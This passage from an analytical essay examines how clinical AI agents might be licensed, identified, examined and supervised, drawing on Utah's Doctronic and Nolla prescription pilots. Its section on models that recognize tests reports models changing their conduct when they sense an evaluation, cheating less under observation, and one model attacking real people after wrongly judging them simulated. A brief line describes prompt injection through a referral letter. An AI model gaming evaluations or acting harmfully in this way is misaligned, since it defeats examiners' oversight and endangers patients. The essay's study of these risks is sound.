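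On balance, the human-only side has a good case for reserving the title of physician for people. Its case is weaker against a separate permit that lets a company run a named system for a short list of tasks. Pharmacists and pharmacies have long held different licenses, and a state could add a permit for clinical AI without calling the system a doctor.

### Connecting the license to a running agent

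Whoever holds the license, a patient or pharmacy needs to know whether it covers the agent they are dealing with, and they can't rely on the agent to tell them. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, to stop its bots from posing as licensed clinicians. According to Sherman's slides, the bots made up Pennsylvania license numbers when testers asked for them.

Chan and colleagues propose three pieces of infrastructure that could help. *Identity binding* verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions, much as a license plate and a registry link a car to a driver. *Certification*, which for them covers more than an examiner's verdict, means making, verifying and revoking claims about an agent, such as which tools it can access and how much autonomy it is allowed. An *agent ID* identifies one instance of an agent and links to its certificates.

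These pieces would probably rely on digital signatures. A digital signature is a string of numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but that anyone can check with a matching public key. For the blood-pressure agent, the process might go like this:

1. The regulator records the license in a registry, including the company, the system version, the permitted drugs and the expiry date.
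2. The regulator gives the company a signed credential containing the same details. If the company adds a drug to the list, the signature no longer matches.
3. Whenever the company starts an instance, it gives that instance an identifier and a short-lived credential of its own, which the company signs and links to the license.
4. The instance attaches its credential to each prescription and signs the prescription with its own key. An impostor who had copied the credential would not have the key.
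5. The pharmacy's computer checks the signatures and the list of drugs, then asks the registry whether the license is still valid. If any check fails, it rejects the prescription.

In the last step, the pharmacy checks the registry to see whether the company's license has been revoked. If it checks only once a day, an agent can go on prescribing for up to a day after the company loses its license, but if it checks every time, a fault at the registry can stop patients from getting their pills.

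The company or the doctor wouldn't have to be named to everyone. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity and release it only to authorized parties, for instance for legal action. Agent IDs would need to be widely adopted, though, since an ID is of little use to a pharmacy whose computer can't recognize it. An ID also might not stay attached, because people can strip out metadata and may be able to remove watermarks.

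In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) review protocols such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents communicate with each other. They find that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical authorization to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave it authority had any right to do so. A pharmacy could therefore confirm that an agent had logged in correctly without knowing whom to sue if it caused harm.

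Blycha and colleagues would fill this gap with an independent registry, in which each AI system is a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company. Each system would carry machine-readable legal terms, which software would check every time the agent acts. Withdrawing the agent's authority would work as a "legal kill switch". This fits the combined license above quite well, because the AI appears in the registry without holding the rights and duties itself. For now the registry is only a design, and Blycha and colleagues list its threat model, its basis in legislation and its empirical validation among the open questions.

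Companies would also need a reason to take part. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a scheme for agents that use people's online accounts, for example to shop or book travel. Platforms can't refuse an agent merely for being automated if it meets requirements on authorization, auditing and security, but they can block agents that don't. In medicine, the equivalent reward would be that pharmacies fill a certified agent's prescriptions. Certification would achieve little if pharmacies also filled prescriptions from uncertified agents.

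#### What a certificate can't prove

A valid signature shows who made a claim and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the claim is true. It can be equally valid on a claim that an inspector can check against the system's setup, such as "This agent cannot order controlled substances," and on a prediction from test results, such as "This agent recognizes a heart attack."

It is also hard to know which software is actually running. The credential might include a fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone edits the files. But the pharmacy can't see inside the company's data center, so a careless or dishonest company could run different software and attach the approved fingerprint. Special chips can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, which would make this harder, as long as people trust the chip and its maker.

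An agent can be manipulated even when its software has been verified. Someone might hide instructions in a referral letter that trick the agent into prescribing a drug the patient doesn't need. The prescription would come from a licensed company, an approved version and a properly identified instance, and every signature would be valid. The certificate would not have stopped the prescription, though it would help investigators trace it afterward.

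### A thousand doctors and a thousand copies

Copies of an AI agent are hard to identify. They also change the pattern of harm, even when each copy is as reliable as a doctor.

Suppose 1,000 doctors treat 1,000 patients each, a million in all. Each doctor has an independent 1% chance of holding a dangerous misconception, such as a wrong maximum dose. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that a doctor who holds it harms all of their patients, though a real misconception would harm only some. On average, 10 doctors will hold the misconception and harm 10,000 patients in total.

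If 1,000 copies of one model replaced the doctors, and the model had the same 1% chance of having the misconception, the expected harm would still be 10,000 patients, because 1% of a million is 10,000. But either all the copies would have the misconception or none of them would.

| | 1,000 independent doctors | 1,000 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of patients harmed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
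| Chance that nobody is harmed | About 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance that all million are harmed | Effectively zero | 1% |
| Standard deviation (typical distance from the average) | About 3,100 patients | About 99,500 patients |

With the doctors, there is roughly a 96% chance that between 4,000 and 16,000 patients are harmed. That is terrible but predictable, so hospitals and insurers can plan for it. With the copies, there is a 99% chance of a much better outcome and a 1% chance of a national catastrophe.

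A mistake shared by all 1,000 copies of a model can be worse than independent mistakes by doctors, even if the average number of patients harmed is the same. A health system that can treat 10,000 extra patients can't necessarily treat a million, so when a shared mistake harms many people, the later patients may do much worse than the earlier ones. Second opinions also stop working, because another copy of the model certainly has the same misconception, while another doctor probably doesn't. For the same reason, an examiner who has found the misconception in one copy learns nothing by testing the other 999 for it.

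Doctors are not fully independent of one another, because they read the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. For years many of them advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which raises the risk of sudden infant death. Doctors' errors are therefore partly correlated, while those of identical software copies are totally correlated.

Using many different models would seem to be the obvious remedy, but it works only as far as their errors really are independent. Suppose each of the 1,000 doctors is replaced by a different AI system, and the correlation between any two systems' chances of having the misconception is $\rho$, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The standard deviation of the number of patients harmed is then:

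$$1000\sqrt{1000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \times (1 + 999\rho)}$$

When $\rho$ is 0, this gives the doctors' figure of about 3,100, and when $\rho$ is 1, the copies' figure of about 99,500. With this many systems, a correlation of just 0.1 gives about 31,600, ten times the figure for independent doctors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models across two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match only a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even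 when they came from different developers.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. They also found that a model grading other models' answers tends to favor models similar to itself. These findings matter for any plan to have one AI check another's prescriptions.

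These results come from models now well behind the best ones, and from tests that are very different from a consultation with a patient. The 60% figure is also not a value of $\rho$, since it only covers questions that both models got wrong. This evidence is too weak to put a number on correlated failure in medicine, but it does suggest that buying from several companies gives less protection than it appears to, especially if they all build on the same base model. This is a good reason to put the base model in the registry, even if it doesn't get its own license. A regulator could then see that, say, eight licensed companies with two million patients between them all depend on one model.

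Copying also has an advantage, because one correction can reach every copy. If ten doctors out of 1,000 are wrong about a drug's maximum dose, someone has to find and retrain each of them. A company that finds the same mistake in its agent can correct it once and send the correction to every copy, perhaps the same day.

The mistake may also be easier to find. Suppose the million patients arrive evenly over a year, and the wrong dose causes an obvious injury in one of every 1,000 patients who receive it. A doctor with the misconception will see about one such injury in the year and might well attribute it to bad luck. The copies together will cause about 19 in the first week. If someone collects the reports in one place and stops the agent then, about 19,000 patients will have had the wrong dose instead of a million. If nobody compares the clinics' reports, each clinic may see one injury and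 also attribute it to bad luck.

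## What a passed examination shows about an AI agent

The three Steps of the USMLE take four days in all, and a doctor who passes them may practice for forty years. Licensing therefore relies on inferring from a doctor's exam answers how well they would handle what the exam didn't cover. This inference works fairly well for people. AI systems now do extremely well on the same kind of exam, but there is good reason to doubt that their scores support the same inference.

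### Why a few days of questions can license a doctor

A candidate who correctly answers a question about which antibiotics are dangerous for a patient on the blood thinner warfarin probably learned the answer in medical school and came across it again on a hospital ward. On that ward she also learned to notice when a patient has turned gray, and to doubt an old man who insists he is fine. The exam doesn't test these abilities, but people tend to pick them up along with the knowledge it does test. One right answer about warfarin is therefore weak evidence that she has them, and several hundred right answers are fairly strong evidence.

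The limits of human memory also make a passed examination better evidence of understanding. Nobody can memorize the answer to every question an examiner might ask, so for most candidates the easiest way to pass is to understand some medicine.

An examination therefore doesn't have to measure good doctoring directly, as long as better doctors tend to score higher. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*. They followed 6,898 hospital doctors who had finished internal medicine training between 2016 and 2018, covering 455,120 hospital stays by their Medicare patients. Within seven days, patients whose doctor had scored in the top quarter on the board certification examination were 8.0% less likely to die and 9.3% less likely to be readmitted than patients whose doctor had scored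 in the bottom quarter. About 35 patients in every 1,000 died within seven days, so the difference in mortality is roughly three deaths per 1,000 patients.

The comparison adjusted for differences between hospitals and between patients, so the gap isn't just a result of high scorers working in better hospitals. The gap shrank with time. At 30 days it was 3.5% for deaths, and there was no clear difference in readmissions.

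Supervisors' ratings at the end of residency predicted none of these outcomes, so watching a doctor for years does not always reveal more than a written test. But *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* found that doctors with better ratings for professionalism and communication also got better reviews from patients in their first year of working without supervision.

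The evidence on the USMLE itself is patchier. The review *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* found that in family medicine the scores predicted later examination results, but that the one study to look for a link with supervisors' ratings found none. Any test of doctors is also limited in what it could predict. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* attributes only 5% of the variation in patients' risk of dying to the doctor, compared with 12% to the hospital.

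All of these results are correlations. A state board can rely on them to license people without knowing why high scorers lose fewer patients, as long as new candidates resemble the people studied. An AI agent doesn't resemble them, because it has never worked on a ward and can store far more text than any student. Someone would have to test separately whether AI agents with higher exam scores also lose fewer patients.

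### How well the models score

AI models have been able to pass many professional examinations for some time. In *Evaluating AI Vocational Skills Through Professional Testing*, Noever and Ciolino (2023) gave early models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, practice papers for 1,149 professional certifications. With a pass mark of 70%, GPT-3 passed 39% of them without any preparation. Its successor, GPT-4, had by then passed medical and bar examinations. It also passed all 41 aviation tests in the study, all of which a model from 2020 had failed. Those results would get GPT-4 through the written part of a pilot's training, but a pilot must also pass a flight test.

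Those models are now several generations old. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues describe more recent scores on medical licensing examinations as nearly perfect. Bergman and colleagues propose a median human score on the USMLE as the entry standard, which would therefore exclude few leading models. A bar examination that GPT-4 could pass is unlikely to distinguish between today's models much better.

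The oddest passes in the 2023 results are probably the most informative. GPT-3.5 passed written tests on wine and beer tasting, which Noever and Ciolino attribute to the many web pages on such subjects in its training text. A person who can answer fifty questions about Burgundy has almost certainly drunk some, so the written test is a decent guide to that person's palate. GPT-3.5 answered just as correctly without being able to taste anything.

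### Changing the question

A typical licensing question describes a 58-year-old man with chest pain, gives his blood pressure and lists possible answers. The question's writer has already decided which facts matter, whereas real patients leave out relevant facts and add irrelevant ones. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the "preformulation gap".

*Hx2Dx* (2026) measured something close to this gap in recent models. Each model diagnosed cases twice, once from the full written case and once by asking questions in a conversation. GLM 5.3 Flash did best in conversation, so the researchers removed the diagnoses from its transcripts and gave them to all the other models. They all did better with these transcripts than with their own questions, which means poor questioning had been part of the problem. But they still scored 9.9 to 27.6 percentage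 points lower than on the full written cases, because even GLM 5.3 Flash had failed to obtain some of the information needed for a diagnosis. GPT Luna 6 had the largest drop, from 83.9% on the written cases to 56.3% on the transcripts.

Multiple-choice exams also help models by listing the possible answers. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) attributes most of the models' multiple-choice accuracy to their use of the options. In another of its tests, resident physicians and three models questioned the same simulated patient in 60 difficult cases. The residents got 48% right on average, and the models got between 25% and 28%. The best of those models was GPT-4o, which is badly out of date, so I would not rely much on the size of that gap today.

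An examination's format can make an AI model look worse than it is. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) re-examined another team's finding that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. That team had required a single letter from A to D and had banned clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote their own version of one of the cases, an asthma attack, and ran it 25 times on each model with a required letter and 25 times with free-text answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got the case wrong every time it had to choose a letter, but recommended emergency care every time it could answer in its own words. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 4 times with letters and all 25 times with free text, while two of Anthropic's Claude models were right every time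 in both formats.

They then ran six models on 60 of the original team's cases, and the overall effect reversed. When they rewrote the cases as patients' messages and let the models answer freely, average accuracy fell slightly, from 81.8% to 78.7%. With a pass mark of 80%, the models' average score would have been a pass before these changes and a fail after them.

On the four clear emergencies, the share of answers that counted as not urgent enough rose from 17% to 50%. But every free-text answer counted this way told the patient to get care the same day, which the scoring rules placed in the category for 24 to 48 hours. Many free-text answers also told the patient to check something first and go to the emergency room if the result was bad. A doctor on the phone would do much the same, but this earns no credit in a test that ends after one message.

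### Models that did well until people used them

Bean and colleagues, at Oxford, tested whether a model's knowledge reaches the person who needs it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK to play the patients and randomly assigned each to one of three models or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly used internet search. Each group produced 600 responses.

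| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at some point while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among participants who used the models. The models alone chose the correct next step only 56.3% of the time, and participants who used them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

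Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message contained only part of what the model needed. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which only about a third were right, and participants were barely better than that at picking out the correct ones. Two people described the same kind of brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

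The study also made a comparison for AI similar to the one Gray and colleagues made for doctors. Bean and colleagues selected 236 licensing-style questions on the same conditions and compared each model's score with how well its users did on the scenarios. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. With three models and ten scenarios, the study could easily have missed a weak correlation, but exam scores would have to correlate strongly with users' results to justify a license.

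All three models are old now, and the participants were acting. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with human users and newer models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but they leave open whether users would do better.

When an agent works alone, a patient's mistakes in choosing among its answers matter less than the information he leaves out. An agent that sends the prescription to the pharmacy itself doesn't need the patient to pick the right answer from a list. It still needs to find out that he has stopped taking his blood thinner, either because he mentions it or because the agent asks.

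### Memorized questions and uneven ability

A base model learns from an enormous amount of text, which may include old examination questions and their answers. If the model's examination includes one of those questions, a right answer may show only that the model has memorized it. Medical students practice on old questions too, but no student has read nearly all of them. Noever and Ciolino used practice tests that anyone could find online, so their results may reflect memorization.

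New, secret questions prevent an AI agent from passing because it was trained on them, but perhaps only once. Most leading models run on their developer's computers, so the developer receives every question word for word during the examination. It could then train the next version on them, even by accident. Examiners would need new questions for each sitting, a binding promise from the developer to delete the questions, or a copy of the system to run on their own machines.

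Uneven ability is harder to deal with. Doctors have gaps too, but examiners know roughly where to look for them, and a doctor who can manage a rare lung disease can nearly always recognize a severe asthma attack. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 and two other models answered patients' questions about breathing problems. Many of the answers were accurate and safe, but all three models made major safety errors, particularly in acute and high-risk cases.

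A high average score can hide complete failure on one kind of case. Suppose an exam has 1,000 cases, of which 20 are emergencies. An agent that handles every routine case correctly and misses every emergency scores 98%. It is hard to imagine a human candidate answering this way, so examiners have had little reason to guard against it.

### Models that recognize a test

Human candidates know when they are sitting an examination, but this does little harm because knowing it doesn't give them the answers. The same is true when an examination tests an AI system's medical knowledge, but not when it tests the system's conduct. For example, an examiner might want to know whether the blood-pressure agent looks up each patient's last reading or sometimes invents one to finish the job. If the agent can tell that it is being tested, it might look up every reading during the test and then invent some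 at the clinic.

Current models often consider whether they are being tested. In December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published its findings from testing models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

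A model can consider whether it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would, but Anthropic's audits suggest that Mythos 5.2 doesn't always. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the company's finding that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three other recent models. cheema objects that the company gives little idea of how, or how much, those choices changed. The direction matters because an agent that becomes more careful in a test would mislead an examiner much more dangerously than one that becomes clumsier.

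peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, has one measurement of the direction. In a task designed to tempt a model into cheating, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the figure fell to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. This was one artificial task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls the result very tentative. If a clinical agent behaved in the same way, though, the examiner would see only about one shortcut for every five that it took with patients.

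An agent can also mistake a real situation for a test. During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. An agent that has been through thousands of mock consultations might likewise mistake a real patient for a simulated one.

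### What software makes possible

An AI agent can take thousands of test cases in a night, with no memory of earlier attempts. If it gives dangerous advice in 3% of its attempts at a case, a single attempt will probably miss the problem, but a hundred attempts have a 95% chance of exposing it.

Examiners can also present the same case twice with only one detail changed. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes how ChatGPT Health's advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly toward less urgent care, when the patient's family or friends played down the symptoms. A human candidate who saw both versions would guess what the examiner was testing.

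The clearest advantage of examining software rather than people is in testing how it handles rare emergencies. A family doctor may go years without seeing a particular emergency, and an examination for people has room for at most one or two questions about it. Examiners could write 500 versions of the same emergency to test an AI agent.

Large numbers also allow statements about safety that no human examination can support. If an agent makes a dangerous error in a proportion $p$ of cases, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent cases without one is

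$$(1-p)^n$$

An agent that errs once in 1,000 cases on average has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error, so an agent that does so probably errs less often than that. Showing that errors are rarer than one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 cases without an error, which would require a lot of computing but is possible. Copies of the same version are identical, so the result covers all of them.

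The calculation assumes that the cases resemble the patients the agent will meet. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* uses simulated patients for validation, and they are the only practical way to reach such numbers. But when Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with AI models playing the patients, the simulated patients did much better than real people had. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their success on a given scenario was unrelated to how often real people succeeded on it. Better models may make more realistic patients, but until someone has checked them against real people, 300,000 simulated cases may give a very precise estimate of something other than how the agent performs with real patients.

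### A better examination

An examination for the blood-pressure agent should test the whole deployed system on new, unpublished cases and give it a working copy of a clinic's records to search. Each case should begin with what a patient might type, such as "need my pills again", and leave the agent to find out the rest. *MTDiag* (2026) tests whether a model can conduct the conversation well enough to reach the right diagnosis, which is close to what a licensing body needs to know. Examiners should mark the agent's questions separately from its decision, since *Hx2Dx* shows that a model can fall short on either. In some cases, the right decision should be to refuse the renewal or call a doctor.

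Emergencies need their own pass mark, so that success on many easy renewals can't make up for a missed stroke. Each case should also appear in several wordings and formats, and the agent's lowest score across them should count as well as its average. Examiners could check whether the agent recognizes tests by running matched cases with and without signs of a test, as peralice did. A large difference between the two would be a reason to distrust the rest of the results.

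Marking free-text answers is slow, and doctors don't always agree with the answer key. When a physician reviewed 15 disputed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues, the care the physician thought appropriate fell within the official range for only six. Several doctors should therefore agree on the key before any agent takes the exam. AI graders could do much of the routine marking, with doctors checking a sample, though models tend to give higher marks to answers from similar models. Patients' opinions can't replace doctors' marking. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between three chatbots' answers, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally highly.

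The last part should involve real people. A few hundred members of the public could work through scenarios with either the agent or their usual sources, as in the Oxford study, and the agent would pass only if the people using it did better. Trials with patients would come next. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes trials that randomly assign doctors or whole institutions to use a model or not, and notes a trade-off in what to measure. Deaths matter most, but they are rare and have many causes besides the model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between Gray's top and bottom scorers, a trial would need about 65,000 patients in each group, and more if it assigned whole hospitals. Few developers will run a trial of that size before asking for a license, so most agents would see their first patients before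 anyone knew their effect on deaths.

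## How much supervised practice earns independence

New surgeons also treat their first patients before anyone knows how well those patients will do, so a more experienced surgeon stays in the room. The proposals to license AI include the same stage, and Utah has been testing a version with real patients since January 2026. It is hard to decide when the supervisor can leave. A hospital may be satisfied after watching a new surgeon operate five or ten times, but that many cases would show almost nothing about an AI agent, and even several hundred show less than one might expect.

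### What a supervisor sees

A written examination can test whether a resident knows what to do if an artery starts to bleed during gallbladder surgery, but not whether she spots the bleeding early, keeps her hands steady, or asks for help before she makes things worse. A supervisor sees all of this, as well as the mistakes she starts to make and then corrects, which leave no trace in the patient's record.

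Some supervision continues after residency. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, requires a hospital to evaluate a surgeon's work after granting new privileges. Often a colleague, known as a proctor, watches the surgeon's first few operations under them.

The best-known evidence that surgeons' skill can be judged by watching them operate comes from *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery*, by John Birkmeyer and colleagues (2013). Twenty surgeons in Michigan each submitted a video of themselves performing a keyhole gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation. At least ten other surgeons rated the technical skill in each video from 1 to 5, without knowing who was operating. The average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. Birkmeyer and colleagues then compared the ratings with the outcomes of 10,343 patients. Complications followed 14.5% of operations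 by the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons and 5.2% of those by the highest-rated quarter. The death rates were 0.26% and 0.05%, respectively.

Each quarter contained only five surgeons, who had volunteered and picked their own videos. Even so, the raters could tell a striking amount from a single operation. Gray and colleagues, by contrast, found that supervisors' ratings at the end of residency predicted none of the hospital outcomes they examined. The two studies cover different specialties, so the contrast may not mean much. But a stranger closely watching one piece of work probably has an advantage over a program director summing up a colleague of several years.

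### Doctronic's prescription renewals

The closest thing to a medical residency for AI is a pilot program in Utah. In October 2025, Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service, signed the state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The state promised not to enforce certain licensing rules for 12 months while Doctronic's AI renewed existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it did not license the AI.

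The original list had 192 drugs, including birth control pills, blood thinners such as apixaban, and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The state later removed two, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. The AI may not start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription network, and she then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent lab tests and changes in her health. The system approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Pharmacists can see that an AI produced the renewal and can request a doctor's review.

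Under the agreement, doctors would review renewals for the first 250 patients before they reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would review every decision after it was made, and then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state has since tightened the first step. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, doctors must now review 250 prescriptions in each group of medications, and the office must give its approval, before the AI can renew drugs in that group without prior review. If the groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors will check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

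In May, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information about the rest. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases, and at least one of the two doctors agreed with 97% of the recommendations. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them.

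These are decent results for a new system, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review. A second doctor looked only at cases where the first had not agreed with the AI, so the extra review could raise the 97% agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they would not know about a fainting spell if the AI had never asked about one. In May the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, which would at least let reviewers check the AI's information against another source.

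Fortune (2026) reported a much higher figure from Doctronic, which said its system matches human clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. According to the company's proposal to the state, this figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. Doctronic's two founders were among those who wrote the study. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, so the study provides little evidence about whether an AI can tell that a drug a patient has taken for six years no longer suits her.

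About three months in, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

### The fight over the pilot

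Eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter on April 20 calling on the state to suspend the program immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. Their main clinical objection was that a renewal is a medical decision, because someone has to check each time whether the drug and dose are still appropriate and the side effects acceptable. A patient whose prescription is renewed without that check can stay on an outdated treatment for years.

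The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot program before launch and that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal. It described the board's role as advisory and complained in a footnote that the members had acted outside a public meeting. It also invited the board to review the program's data and future proposals.

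Pointing to physician review was a good answer to the board's objection in April, but it stops working when the first phase ends. The program is meant to find out whether doctors can stop checking each renewal, so their current checks don't address worries about what happens after they stop.

Relations have improved since then, and the board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the office. A set of slides on the group, *AI in Clinical Medicine*, lists "No framework for competency, scope, or oversight" among the gaps that remain.

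Opposition continued outside Utah on July 30, when Public Citizen and ten other organizations asked the Federation of State Medical Boards to urge its members to oppose AI renewal systems until further review. They argued that a short period of full review creates a path for AI to act alone, and that a doctor's supervision can become "rubber-stamp approval" where administrators value speed. They want boards to require records of when doctors override the AI. The American College of Physicians argued more narrowly that agreement rates alone don't show the tool is safe to use independently.

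Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, objected that companies were setting their own benchmarks, persuading regulators to accept them, and deploying first with a promise to study performance later. The office replies in its FAQ that applicants only propose benchmarks, which it and the relevant agency must approve. Both accounts can be true. The benchmark list in Doctronic's proposal includes measures such as the approval rate and doctors' agreement with the AI, but gives no pass mark for any of them.

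### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Utah was more exact with Nolla Health, whose pilot began in October 2026. Nolla's AI issues new prescriptions, so it has to make a diagnosis. A customer scans her face with a $4.99-a-month app and fills in a medical history. The AI then scores the severity of her acne and picks from eight topical treatments. Nolla's chief executive told reporters that the worst they do is irritate or dry the skin. The AI may not treat minors, severe cases, or anyone pregnant or breastfeeding.

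According to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026), doctors must review the first 100 prescriptions before they go to a pharmacy. For the next 400 patients, the AI sends the prescription itself and a doctor reviews it afterward in a weekly batch. After that, a doctor checks a monthly sample of at least 10% of prescriptions, though Becker's Hospital Review reported that the sample is weekly. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla 12 months from the day it makes the AI available.

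According to the office's FAQ, two Utah physicians must also independently approve each early prescription. The AI can leave the first stage only if it agrees with the doctors at least 95% of the time and never misses a "hard stop", such as a pregnancy. The FAQ also mentions a record covering "hundreds of cases", which seems inconsistent with a first stage of 100 prescriptions. If a severe adverse event occurs later, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to full physician review. This is stricter than the usual treatment of surgeons, who can operate alone the day after a patient dies.

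### What a clean record proves

Suppose 100 of Nolla's prescriptions pass without a serious error. The true error rate could be zero, or the AI could have been lucky. The formula for a clean run of test cases, $(1-p)^n$, applies to real patients too. The usual approach is to find the error rate $p$ at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance, and to treat anything higher as implausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

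The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for small $p$ the logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$. This result, which statisticians call the rule of three, is a 95% upper bound.

| Cases without a serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Point in the Utah pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Nolla starts prescribing without prior review |
| 250 | 1.2% | Doctronic does the same for one medication group |
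| 500 | 0.6% | Nolla moves to sampling |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | Doctronic moves to sampling, under the original agreement |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | Far beyond either pilot's full review |

An agent that makes a serious error in 1% of cases would have a 37% chance of completing Nolla's first stage without making one. A single serious error in 500 cases raises the upper bound on the serious error rate from 0.6% to about 0.95%.

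Whether a 3% error rate is acceptable depends on how much harm an error could do. For a cream that might irritate someone's skin, it seems fine, and Utah was sensible to start there. For a blood thinner, even 0.24% could mean 240 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. Utah rightly requires more cases for Doctronic than for Nolla, but the increase is far from proportional to the difference in possible harm.

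All these bounds are optimistic because they assume that cases are independent, reviewers notice every serious error, and later patients resemble the early ones.

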